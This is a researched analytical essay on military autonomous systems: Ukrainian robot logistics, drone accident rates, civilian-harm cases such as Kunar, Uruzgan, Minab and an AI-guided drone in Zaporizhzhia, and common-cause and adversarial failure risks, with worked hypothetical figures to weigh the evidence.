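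Using robots to evacuate the wounded is newer than using them for resupply. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in early 2026 that robotic evacuations had been "sporadic" only six months before, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 7,000 missions in January*. These evacuations spare stretcher bearers the dangerous trip, but the wounded soldier still has to make it, and without a medic.

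Some units have gone well beyond trials. The Lowy Institute reports that one colonel said robots handle 70 per cent of his brigade's frontline logistics. The government aims for 100 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026).

All the mission figures come from the Ukrainian government or bodies that work with it. The ministry says units record every mission in DELTA, its combat information system, and Fedorov told UNITED24 Media (2026) that another reporting system, e-Points, verifies the results. But the military has ordered nearly 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots through the e-Points programme, which may give units a reason to overreport. Outsiders can't check the records or tell on how many missions the robots reached their destination.

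The ministry publishes mission counts but not vehicle losses. It has contracted for more than 22,000 vehicles in 2026, nearly twice the number for all of 2025, but only some of these will replace losses. Others will equip new units, and some may not have arrived. The Lowy Institute quotes a soldier whose unit used one vehicle for 18 trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move. This shows that a vehicle can last for weeks, but one example doesn't establish how long most of them last.

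The ministry also doesn't say how many soldiers' lives the robots have saved, only that each mission represents lives "potentially saved". Suppose two soldiers would otherwise have made each of the 100,000 trips. If each soldier had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying on a trip, the robots saved 200 lives; if the chance was 1 in 100, they saved 2,000. If commanders would have called off half the trips rather than send people, both numbers fall by half. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi has argued that units using robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, but this is a forecast and doesn't measure casualties.

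The robots have still very probably saved many soldiers, because they carry out missions in the most dangerous parts of the front. It is less clear how much autonomy contributed, since people steer many of these vehicles by remote control. Autonomy adds to soldiers' safety only when it lets the robot finish a trip it could not finish under remote control, or lets the operator stay further away.

### Crash rates of uncrewed aircraft

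Uncrewed aircraft have often had higher crash rates than crewed ones. In the five years to 2005, the US Air Force lost 14.2 Predator drones for every 100,000 hours they flew, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack jets. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, quote these figures from an earlier study but think the comparison is incomplete. By the end of that period, Predators had flown about 140,000 hours and A-10s more than 4 million. Accident rates usually fall as a type of aircraft builds up hours and its engineers and crews learn from early mistakes.

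Jaussi and Hoffmann therefore compared the early record of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, with the early records of several crewed Air Force aircraft. They found no significant difference overall. This suggests that much of the gap in the raw figures came from comparing a young aircraft with old ones, though it doesn't prove that the Reaper was equally safe. They present their statistical test as a way to describe the data, not to draw firm conclusions from it.

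The Predator's age doesn't fully explain its accident rate. The Air Force's defence of its drones, *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, puts the early accident rate of the F-16 at 3.68 per 100,000 hours. The Predator's rate at a similar stage was nearly four times as high. According to research that Jaussi and Hoffmann cite, the Air Force acquired the Predator as a technology demonstrator and rushed it into service, which affected the design of its control stations and its early training programmes.

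Human error still contributes to accidents when the pilot is not in the aircraft. Four studies of Predator and Reaper accidents attributed between 42 and 79 per cent of them at least partly to human error, though each counted errors differently. A remote pilot can't feel the aircraft move, which makes a stall harder to recognise.

More recent rates are hard to find. The Air Force last updated its public accident data for the Reaper in 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. From 2015 to 2021, the Air Force averaged 7.2 Reaper accidents a year in the most serious category and lost between four and five Reapers a year in them. Without the flight hours, we can't calculate a rate to compare with that of today's fighters. Predators and Reapers also have human pilots, so their accidents are better evidence about remote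 control than about autonomy.

### Why a lost drone should not count as a lost crew

The Air Force puts its most serious accidents in Class A. When Jaussi and Hoffmann wrote, Class A covered any accident that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or cost at least $2 million. A drone crash in an empty desert is therefore in the same class as a jet crash that kills the crew.

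A $23.6 million Reaper drone came down in the Middle East on 31 August 2025, on its first flight after an engine change, but nobody was hurt, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*. By contrast, accidents with US military aircraft killed 25 service members and civilian employees and destroyed 14 aircraft in the first ten months of fiscal year 2024, PBS News (2025) reports.

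The A-10 carries one pilot, so at the older loss rates it would have had 1.6 pilot deaths per 100,000 hours if every loss had been fatal. Predator crashes would have matched that rate if about one in nine had killed someone on the ground. If half the A-10 pilots had ejected safely, one in 18 would have been enough. A force can therefore lose many more drones than jets and still have fewer deaths among its own personnel.

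A lost drone can still endanger soldiers. For example, a platoon that was depending on its camera may walk into an ambush. Deaths, financial losses and failed missions are best reported separately, because a single accident rate doesn't show which of them is rising.

Some people remain at risk even when nobody is on board. Maintainers still change engines and handle fuel and weapons. Recovery teams may have to enter dangerous places to retrieve a wreck or a stranded robot, although Task & Purpose reported that US forces destroyed the wreck of a Reaper that crashed in August 2025 instead of retrieving it. In Ukraine, soldiers still have to load the robots and unload them at the front.

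Both crewed and uncrewed aircraft can endanger people under their flight path. After the Michigan F-16 crash, officials ordered everyone within a mile to leave, according to Republic World's *US F-16 Fighting Falcon Crashes In Michigan*. A local official believed that nobody on the ground had been hurt. MilitarySpot reports that an Air Force safety official once said he would rather have the service's drones over his house than private planes, which had more than 12 accidents per 100,000 hours. But accidents are defined differently for the two kinds of aircraft, and the risk to people on the ground depends on how often aircraft crash into occupied places, which an overall accident rate doesn't measure.

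### What happens when an enemy adapts

Auto GCAS has the narrow task of keeping the jet from hitting the ground. The software can measure the danger by comparing the jet's predicted path with the terrain, and a pull-up removes the danger within seconds. The default is also safe, because the pilot keeps flying when the software does nothing.

Ground robots meet fewer of these conditions. Carrying boxes along a known route is a fairly narrow task, but the risk from mines and attack drones is much harder to measure than the height of a hill. A slow vehicle can seldom dodge an attack. By default it stops, which is safe for the soldiers who stayed behind but may be fatal for a wounded passenger. The robots can fail often and still save soldiers, because the force usually loses only a machine and its cargo. They would save far fewer if soldiers regularly went out to retrieve the machines.

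An enemy can undermine each of these conditions:

- **Narrow task.** Keeping a jet off the ground remains the same task in wartime. Driving along a supply route becomes a harder one if the enemy mines the road and the robot has to find its way around.
- **Measurable danger.** Hills don't move to defeat the software, though an enemy might interfere with the data that tells the jet where it is. For a ground robot, last week's safe route may be this week's ambush.
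- **Fast response.** Pulling up saves a jet from the ground but may lift it into view of a missile battery. This is one reason to keep the pilot's override.
- **Safe default.** A robot that stops after the enemy jams its radio link becomes an easy target, and the enemy may capture it.

An enemy may also attack uncrewed machines more readily because nobody on board will die. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues this about Iran's shooting down of a US Global Hawk drone in 2019 and a Russian fighter's collision with a Reaper in 2023. The US Air Force has lost at least 35 Reapers to combat and accidents in the last few years, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*. We can't use combat losses like these to estimate how many crewed aircraft the enemy would have shot down on the same missions, because the enemy might have held fire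 or commanders might not have sent a crew.

Military robots' reliability under attack deserves as much attention as the number of missions they carry out. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, saw great promise in automated resupply and casualty evacuation, but found that most of the US research programmes they reviewed did not mention safety attributes such as robustness or reliability. An enemy may also target the people who steer, load and repair the robots instead of the robots themselves. To judge whether its robots still protect its soldiers, a force should count casualties among those people as well as the trips on foot that the robots made unnecessary.

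## Mistaken attacks and harm to civilians

A force that counts only its own casualties overlooks the people its weapons kill by mistake. Most unintended civilian deaths result from either misidentification, in which the attacker takes civilians for a military target and aims at them, or collateral damage, in which the attacker aims at a real military target and also hits civilians nearby. A more accurate weapon can reduce collateral damage, but it doesn't protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for fighters.

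### Attacking the wrong target

On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at a mountain observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for the past week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The attack killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. Lewis recounts the incident in *Redefining Human Control*, a paper for CNA (2018).

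Soldiers also attack the wrong people when they connect good intelligence to the wrong person or lose track of who is where. Software could catch some of these mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) suggests a program that warns a crew when it has begun tracking a different vehicle by mistake. Another program would look for a red cross or red crescent that the crew had overlooked, though an enemy may misuse these emblems.

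It is less clear that software would have saved the girl in Kunar. A program trained on pictures of armed men would have had the same misleading cues as the soldiers: a long metal object and no headscarf. Software can also fail where a person would not. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system that had learned to detect people like them. Their tricks included turning somersaults, hiding beneath a cardboard box and pretending to be a fir tree. The system missed people it should have detected, but a program that fails so easily when people behave oddly might also mistake a civilian for a soldier.

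Machine learning may also make it harder to know why somebody became a target. In Pakistan, the US carried out "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour resembled that of militants, without knowing who they were. These strikes killed noncombatants, including several hostages. Lewis thinks using machine learning for such strikes without independent checks would make the reasons for them even less clear and might break the laws of war.

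### Hitting the right target with civilians nearby

Attackers sometimes cause collateral damage knowingly, and the laws of war allow this if the expected civilian deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* distinguishes these expected deaths from those that happen because nobody knew civilians were there or predicted that the strike would set off a second explosion. Better information can prevent many of the unexpected deaths, but reducing the expected ones usually means choosing a different weapon, time or target.

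People watching a target tend to fixate on it and miss passers-by. Lewis and Ilachinski therefore propose software that monitors the surrounding area and sounds an alert when someone enters it. They also propose comparing the latest images of a building with those planners used to estimate the danger to civilians, since a few extra cars outside may mean that a family has arrived. An autonomous weapon could use the same functions to call off its own attack.

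An autonomous weapon could also be worse than a person at avoiding harm to civilians. If its software detects only tanks, it may attack a tank beside a bus queue. A weapon that circles for hours may strike long after the people who launched it checked the area. Deciding whether an expected civilian death would be excessive also requires judging the target's importance, which changes during a battle.

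These proposed benefits are mostly untested in war. Lewis and Ilachinski checked their ideas against a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, and found several tools that might have helped. But finding a useful warning after the fact is much easier than building software that gives it in time without also giving hundreds of false ones. Lewis and Ilachinski also say they do not see militaries seeking new equipment to protect civilians.

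### How often people get it wrong

Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to Lewis's paper for CNA. This may surprise readers who assume that most civilians die because they are too close to a real target.

Lewis and his colleagues originally developed their method to study friendly fire. They reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, operational records and media accounts, then looked for shared causes. In Afghanistan they also used a military database that listed the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. The wider research covers more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years of operations, and CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts their causes into 12 "pathways to harm". Crootof cites this research for the claim that misidentification caused half of all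 *incidents* in Afghanistan, but Lewis's 2018 paper refers to half of *casualties*. The two shares could differ if some kinds of mistake tend to hurt more people per incident.

The true share may be higher than half. A unit that mistakes civilians for fighters and kills them may record them as fighters unless somebody on the ground corrects it. Civilian deaths are probably harder to misrecord when a bomb hits both a real target and a neighbouring house.

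We can't compare this figure directly with a machine's error rate because it measures the share of harm that came from misidentification, not how often soldiers misidentified the people they saw. Misidentification might account for half the harm whether soldiers pick the wrong target in 1 per cent of their attacks or in 5 per cent.

The share of strikes that harm civilians is a more useful measure, which Lewis and Ilachinski also use. Civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20 per cent within a year of several changes to how forces operated there, so a fair comparison sets autonomous systems against soldiers who follow the better procedures.

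### Would a machine without fear do better?

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose view Sparrow criticises, thinks that machines could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has better evidence, even if the delay leads to its destruction. It has no fear, anger or wish for revenge. People under stress often distort new information to fit what they already expect, which a robot need not do. It may also combine data from many sensors faster than a person can.

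Some of the evidence supports him. At checkpoints and along convoy routes in Iraq, US forces harmed more than 500 civilians in the first half of 2005, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. Soldiers tended to fire on cars from much further away than self-defence required. Fear seems a likely reason, and a robot at the checkpoint could have let the cars come closer. Waiting is safer only if the robot replaces the soldiers. If it is guarding people, as it would have been in Kunar, waiting puts them in danger.

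But many mistakes have other causes. In March 2003, two American A-10 pilots near Basra saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was one of the panels that mark friendly vehicles. Their controller told them that no friendly forces were near. They decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked. The convoy was British, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four. A machine might have been less likely to mistake the orange objects for rockets, but it would have received the same false information from the controller.

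An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 is even harder to explain by fear. The crew of a Predator drone, who were in no danger, watched a small group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles stopped so the passengers could pray, then drove away until they were about 12 km from the American troops. Analysts watching the video told the Predator crew there were children in the group, but the troops on the ground never heard this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing or wounding 23 civilians. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan suggested they were women.

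That last detail illustrates the main reply to Arkin, which is that lawful targeting often depends on context. The pilots stopped because of local knowledge that nobody had listed in advance as a reason to stop. Recognising surrender can also require interpretation. A white flag is easy to recognise, but a soldier who drops a rifle may be giving up or reaching for a grenade. Sparrow's example of the unconscious soldier raises the same difficulty. The lawfulness of an attack depends on what the person is doing and intends to do, which has to be inferred from the shapes and movements a camera records.

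People don't always understand the context either. Lewis notes that soldiers in Afghanistan killed several people who seemed to threaten them but turned out to be mentally ill. These cases don't show that software would understand the context any better. Arkin's argument is most convincing where the facts are easy to see and emotion is the main source of error, as with a car that is still far from a checkpoint, and least convincing where someone has to work out what the facts mean.

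### Why drones harmed civilians more often than crewed aircraft

Lewis also compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to harm civilians. He used classified records of air strikes from mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to the Guardian report quoted in Kelly's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*.

People often misread this figure. In a clarification printed in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis says that it applies to each use of force against a target. When a strike harmed civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft. Drones also did not necessarily harm more civilians in total. For example, if crewed aircraft made 1,000 strikes and harmed civilians in 1 per cent of them, and drones made 100 strikes and harmed civilians in 10 per cent,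 each would have made ten harmful strikes.

The result is puzzling because drones have excellent cameras and carry weapons designed to limit damage. Lewis attributes it to how forces chose targets. Drone operations had a complicated chain of command, and different groups didn't share information well. The drones' reputation for precision also led forces to adopt inadequate targeting procedures. The Uruzgan attack, though carried out by helicopters rather than a drone, is an example of how information can get lost between the people watching and the people deciding.

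Drones may also have flown harder missions, such as following suspects through villages. Outsiders can't check how much of the gap this explains, because the records are classified. Lewis says the tenfold figure is specific to that place and period and might not be repeated elsewhere.

Zenko and Wolf produced a larger but weaker estimate, that drone strikes were about thirty times as likely as crewed air strikes to kill a civilian. They acknowledged that no data source was wholly reliable. According to E-International Relations, they compared drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia with crewed strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. The difference may therefore reflect the places and the kinds of target as much as the aircraft.

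People chose the targets for both the drones and the crewed aircraft, so Lewis was comparing two ways of organising human decisions, not testing how well software selects targets. His finding still counts against a common argument for autonomy, that a precise weapon with nobody on board must be safer for civilians. With an autonomous drone in Uruzgan, nobody would have had to pass on the analysts' warning, but the analysts who noticed the children might not have been there either.

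### What a hit rate measures

In Ukraine, last-mile guidance towards a target that an operator has chosen very probably makes drones hit more often despite jamming, but the size of the improvement is harder to establish. The Ukrainian defence ministry says the number of successful AI-guided strikes has risen tenfold since January, but this could happen without any improvement in accuracy if units launched ten times as many guided drones.

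Even a reliable figure for the hit rate would not measure how often the drones hit the right targets. If operators chose a civilian vehicle by mistake one time in ten, and guidance raised the hit rate from 30 to 70 per cent, the drones would hit civilian vehicles in about 7 of every 100 attacks instead of 3.

| Per 100 launches (invented figures) | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
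| Military vehicles hit | 27 | 63 |
| Civilian vehicles hit by mistake | 3 | 7 |
| Drones that miss | 70 | 30 |

The hit rate has more than doubled, and so has the number of civilian vehicles hit, because the guidance software carries out the operator's choices more reliably, including bad ones. But without guidance, the army would need about 233 launches to hit the same 63 military vehicles. It would still hit seven civilian vehicles, and about 163 drones would miss and come down elsewhere. Guidance therefore reduces the danger to civilians if the army stops once it has hit what it needs to, but may increase it if the army launches as many drones as before.

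When the software also chooses the target, its recognition errors matter too. Developers train such systems on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person", according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the New York Times investigation into Russian AI drones. The article describes such drones as more precise than a human pilot, but a drone could recognise every "person" correctly and still fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

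Ukraine has also used such weapons. Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* relays both statements. They are hard to reconcile with the CSIS finding that there were no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, unless CSIS used the term more strictly.

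### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

Human operators had chosen the petrol station. Software on board the drone then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks, according to Ukrainian officers and experts who spoke to the New York Times. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* gives their reasons. Russian drones of this kind had no antennas for remote control and carried a small Nvidia computer. Its data was not encrypted, and investigators found images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of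 object the software was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the hardware in the newspaper's photographs was its own. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, but most of it comes from one side in the war. Experts also disagree about how much independence the drone had. The city's air defence commander said that machines were deciding to strike. Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?* reports that Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute instead described the drone as a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Both descriptions fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system used here, since the operators chose the place and the software chose the object.

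The failure occurred in flight, when the drone hit a building on the way. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI mistook civilians for a military target, and it may have recognised a propane tank correctly. A human pilot might have steered around the building with a working video link, but might also have crashed if jamming had cut the link.

The human decision to attack a petrol station in a city probably mattered more than the crash. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes a real contribution to the enemy's military effort, and these accounts contain no claim that this one did. If the operators knew that it served only civilians, their attack was unlawful regardless of how accurately the software aimed. Thousands of other Ukrainian civilians have died in Russian air attacks, so we can't assume that these three people would have been safe if Russia had used an ordinary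 drone.

The city has since put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition. This may protect a petrol station, but we don't know what a drone does when it can't find its target. If it looks for the next most similar object, the sheeting may shift the danger to other people.

### The school in Minab

Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former US officials. Other reports give somewhat higher totals.

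The missiles apparently hit the place planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was. The land had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

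AI's role is less certain. In September, Arab News reported that the US had not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. Bloomberg's sources later said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, which by then combined more than 150 data sources, and had expected it to detect outdated intelligence. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

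Maven may still have contributed by speeding up target selection. It helped staff do in minutes much of the work of listing proposed targets, which had previously taken hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. It is hard to say whether the faster pace or the cuts mattered more. People had already missed the error for years without Maven, but a slower campaign might have given someone time to look at a recent picture of the site.

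Software might even have prevented the strike. Four years earlier, Lewis and Ilachinski had proposed tools that compare old and new images of a target. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function said it had already found some anomalies. We should be cautious about this claim because it comes from an anonymous source and leaves out how many errors the function misses.

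Minab is better evidence about rushed targeting with AI support than about autonomous weapons, because a cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates does not select its own target. Crootof argued in April that blaming AI would distract from the Pentagon's flawed way of choosing targets, and later reports mostly support her.

### Mistakes and deliberate attacks

Better recognition software can reduce mistakes, but it doesn't stop anyone from killing civilians deliberately, and may make doing so easier. A soldier can refuse an order to fire into a crowd, but a drone that recognises people will attack them if its operators tell it to. The drone lacks pity as well as the fear and anger that Arkin discusses. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece in Help Net Security, describes deliberate use against civilians as the gravest danger of these weapons. We can't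 estimate how likely such use is from Lewis's figures, because he studied forces that were trying to hit military targets.

An attack can be a war crime even if it was not deliberately aimed at civilians. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one in Minab. That is a different accusation from deliberately aiming at children. The White House dismissed the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Crootof, writing before the mission reported, pointed out that if nobody acts wilfully, nobody is criminally liable, which leaves the victims of accidents in war with little hope of redress.

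A risk assessment needs separate estimates for deliberate attacks and mistakes. An army with good intentions and poor software may kill many civilians by accident, and better software would reduce those deaths. But better software may raise the number of deaths if an army attacks civilian areas on purpose.

### Where it is easier to tell targets apart

Defending a ship against missiles is among the easiest settings for autonomous weapons, because software can readily distinguish a missile from an airliner and there are usually few civilians nearby. Lewis also counts underwater warfare and attacks on tactical aircraft and armoured vehicles among the easier cases. He recommends starting with settings like these and moving to harder ones only after learning from them.

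Air defence is easier, but it is still not safe. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Air defence also endangers friendly pilots, because their aircraft look much like the enemy's on radar.

Attacks can go wrong even when the target is a building, which stays where it is. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* notes that the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 should have been a fairly low-uncertainty attack, because the intended target was fixed and known. Minab is another example. People can turn a barracks into a school, and a weapon that checks only the building's location will not detect the change.

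Civilians are hardest to tell from fighters in a town where the fighters wear no uniforms. In February 2010, US snipers in Afghanistan were looking for the men who had just fired on an Afghan army vehicle. They saw a man climb out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon, and killed him. The Afghan police beside them then realised he was a local farmer. A program that identified the object correctly would have helped only if he was unarmed, since a farmer in a war zone may have good reason to carry a gun.

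A setting can also change during a war. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most Iraqi soldiers wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas, so they were fairly easy to identify. But some Iraqi forces used human shields and misused the red crescent, and the Fedayeen Saddam, a paramilitary force, fought without uniforms. The insurgency that followed made identification even harder. An army that had approved an autonomous weapon for the invasion would have needed to retest or withdraw it within months.

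## Failures that repeat across many systems, and dependence on them

A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter makes that mistake once, but if recognition software makes it, every drone running that software can repeat it, perhaps on the same afternoon. This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event makes many systems fail together. A weapon's average error rate doesn't show how likely such a failure is.

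### Fewer errors but more damage

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, bases his case for caution on this problem. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly and lawfully under most conditions, and allows that it may fail less often than a weapon under human control. He worries about how much damage a failing weapon could do before anyone stops it. That depends on its warhead, ammunition, speed and range, and on how long people take to notice the failure and respond.

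A software flaw could make an anti-radar weapon mistake friendly or civilian equipment for enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. If one hits the wrong target, the operator can stop firing. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, and the crew may be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air. Scharre also imagines a reusable drone that carries several missiles and searches for up to 24 hours. With the same flaw, it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

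The software is equally bad in all three weapons, but the harm it could do differs greatly. That harm also grows with the number of copies in use, because they all have the same flaw. Scharre thinks human variety protects an army against mass failure. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

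He compares the autonomous weapon with a similar one whose operator approves each target. He argues that a failure could do more damage without this approval, but this does not establish whether total harm would rise or fall.

### A hundred crews and a hundred machines

A hypothetical army has a hundred crews, each with a 1 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack on any given day, independently of the others. A second army has a hundred identical machines with a shared flaw. An unusual condition, such as a certain angle of sunlight on wet roads, triggers the flaw on 0.5 per cent of days, and on those days every machine makes one wrongful attack.

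| | 100 independent crews | 100 identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful attacks per day | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected total over 200 days | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of ten or more on one day | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that a 30-day trial finds none | practically zero | 86% |

The machines do half as much harm on average, but on about one day in 200 they make a hundred wrongful attacks. The first army would have a day with ten or more wrongful attacks only about once every 36,000 years.

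Someone who cares only about total harm should prefer the autonomous systems, but there are good reasons to care about the worst day too. Hospitals that could treat the victims of one attack a day may not cope with a hundred attacks at once, and the other side may mistake the hundred attacks for a deliberate offensive. The army may also see no sign of such a day in a short trial.

Real crews are less independent than these. They follow the same orders and use the same intelligence, and the outdated database entry behind the Minab school strike could have misled any crew. If false intelligence led all hundred crews to attack wrongly on one day in 1,000, the first army would also have disasters, but only a fifth as often as the second.

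The outcome also depends on how quickly someone intervenes. If the machines attack one after another on a bad day and officers halt them after ten wrongful attacks, the daily average falls to 0.05. If all the machines attack within a minute, the officers will be too late to stop them.

Officials may misjudge how often serious failures will happen. Scharre notes that a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft sounds safe, but could lead to hundreds of such attacks in a campaign with several million encounters. Organisations are also poor at estimating these chances. After NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that its managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer.

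### Normal accidents and high reliability

Some disasters start with several small failures that would be harmless separately, rather than with the single flaw or event that starts a common-cause failure. Charles Perrow called such disasters "normal accidents" because he thought some systems were bound to have them eventually. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can fully predict, and the systems are "tightly coupled", which means one failure leads to the next so fast that people have little time to step in.

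His main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979:

1. A seal leaked, and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators.
3. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as its designers intended. It then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Its warning light failed too.

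All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

Modern weapons have many parts that could interact like this. Rigorous testing can cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines, according to figures Scharre cites. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines of code, would still contain about 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Many may never matter, but testers can't try every combination of circumstances in which one might.

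Perrow recommended weighing the worst that each dangerous system could do against the cost of the alternatives, then deciding whether to accept it, redesign it or abandon it.

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more hopeful. They point out that some groups run dangerous systems for decades with few accidents because they train hard, expect failure and investigate near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After losing one of them, the USS Thresher, it began SUBSAFE, a programme that controls the design, materials, construction and testing of each submarine. By 2003 the Navy had lost only one more, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

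The two views conflict less than they seem to, because SUBSAFE shows that an organisation can make accidents much rarer, while Perrow argues that it can't make them impossible. Scharre doubts that armed forces in general could copy the programme, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. The programme seems even harder to apply to cheap autonomous drones that get new software every few weeks, since nobody will inspect each one as carefully as a submarine.

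### When an enemy looks for the flaw

Both theories need adjusting for war because an enemy has strong reasons to find out what makes a weapon fail, whereas nobody at Three Mile Island was trying to cause a meltdown.

Perrow explained how unlikely combinations of failures eventually happen by chance, but an enemy can also cause one deliberately and choose the day. Suppose the enemy has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the flaw in the hundred machines during a 200-day campaign, and can then trigger it on 20 days before engineers fix it. That adds 200 expected wrongful attacks to the 100 that would happen by accident, so the machines would make 300 in total, compared with 200 by the crews.

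High-reliability organisations learn from frequent small failures. But an enemy that finds a way to make autonomous systems fail may keep it secret until it can do the most damage, so the force may have no near misses to study. SUBSAFE's record covers losses outside combat, where no enemy is adapting to improvements in the submarines.

Deception also works on soldiers, who attack dummy tanks and fall for false radio messages. Scharre argues that people still have some protection machines lack, because they can question an order that makes no sense, such as one to strike their own base.

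**Unfamiliar conditions** can cause failures without enemy action. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the jets crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The testers knew about the date line but had not discovered its effect on the software. Each jet had its own pilot, so having different human operators does not prevent a common-cause failure in equipment they all share.

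Software that learns from examples can also become less accurate as a war goes on. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of soldiers changing their uniforms, which may make them harder for the software to recognise. Their short paper doesn't measure how often this happens. A change of uniform could confuse human soldiers too, but their officers can tell them about it, whereas drones may need new training data. Until they get it, every copy of the software will be less accurate.

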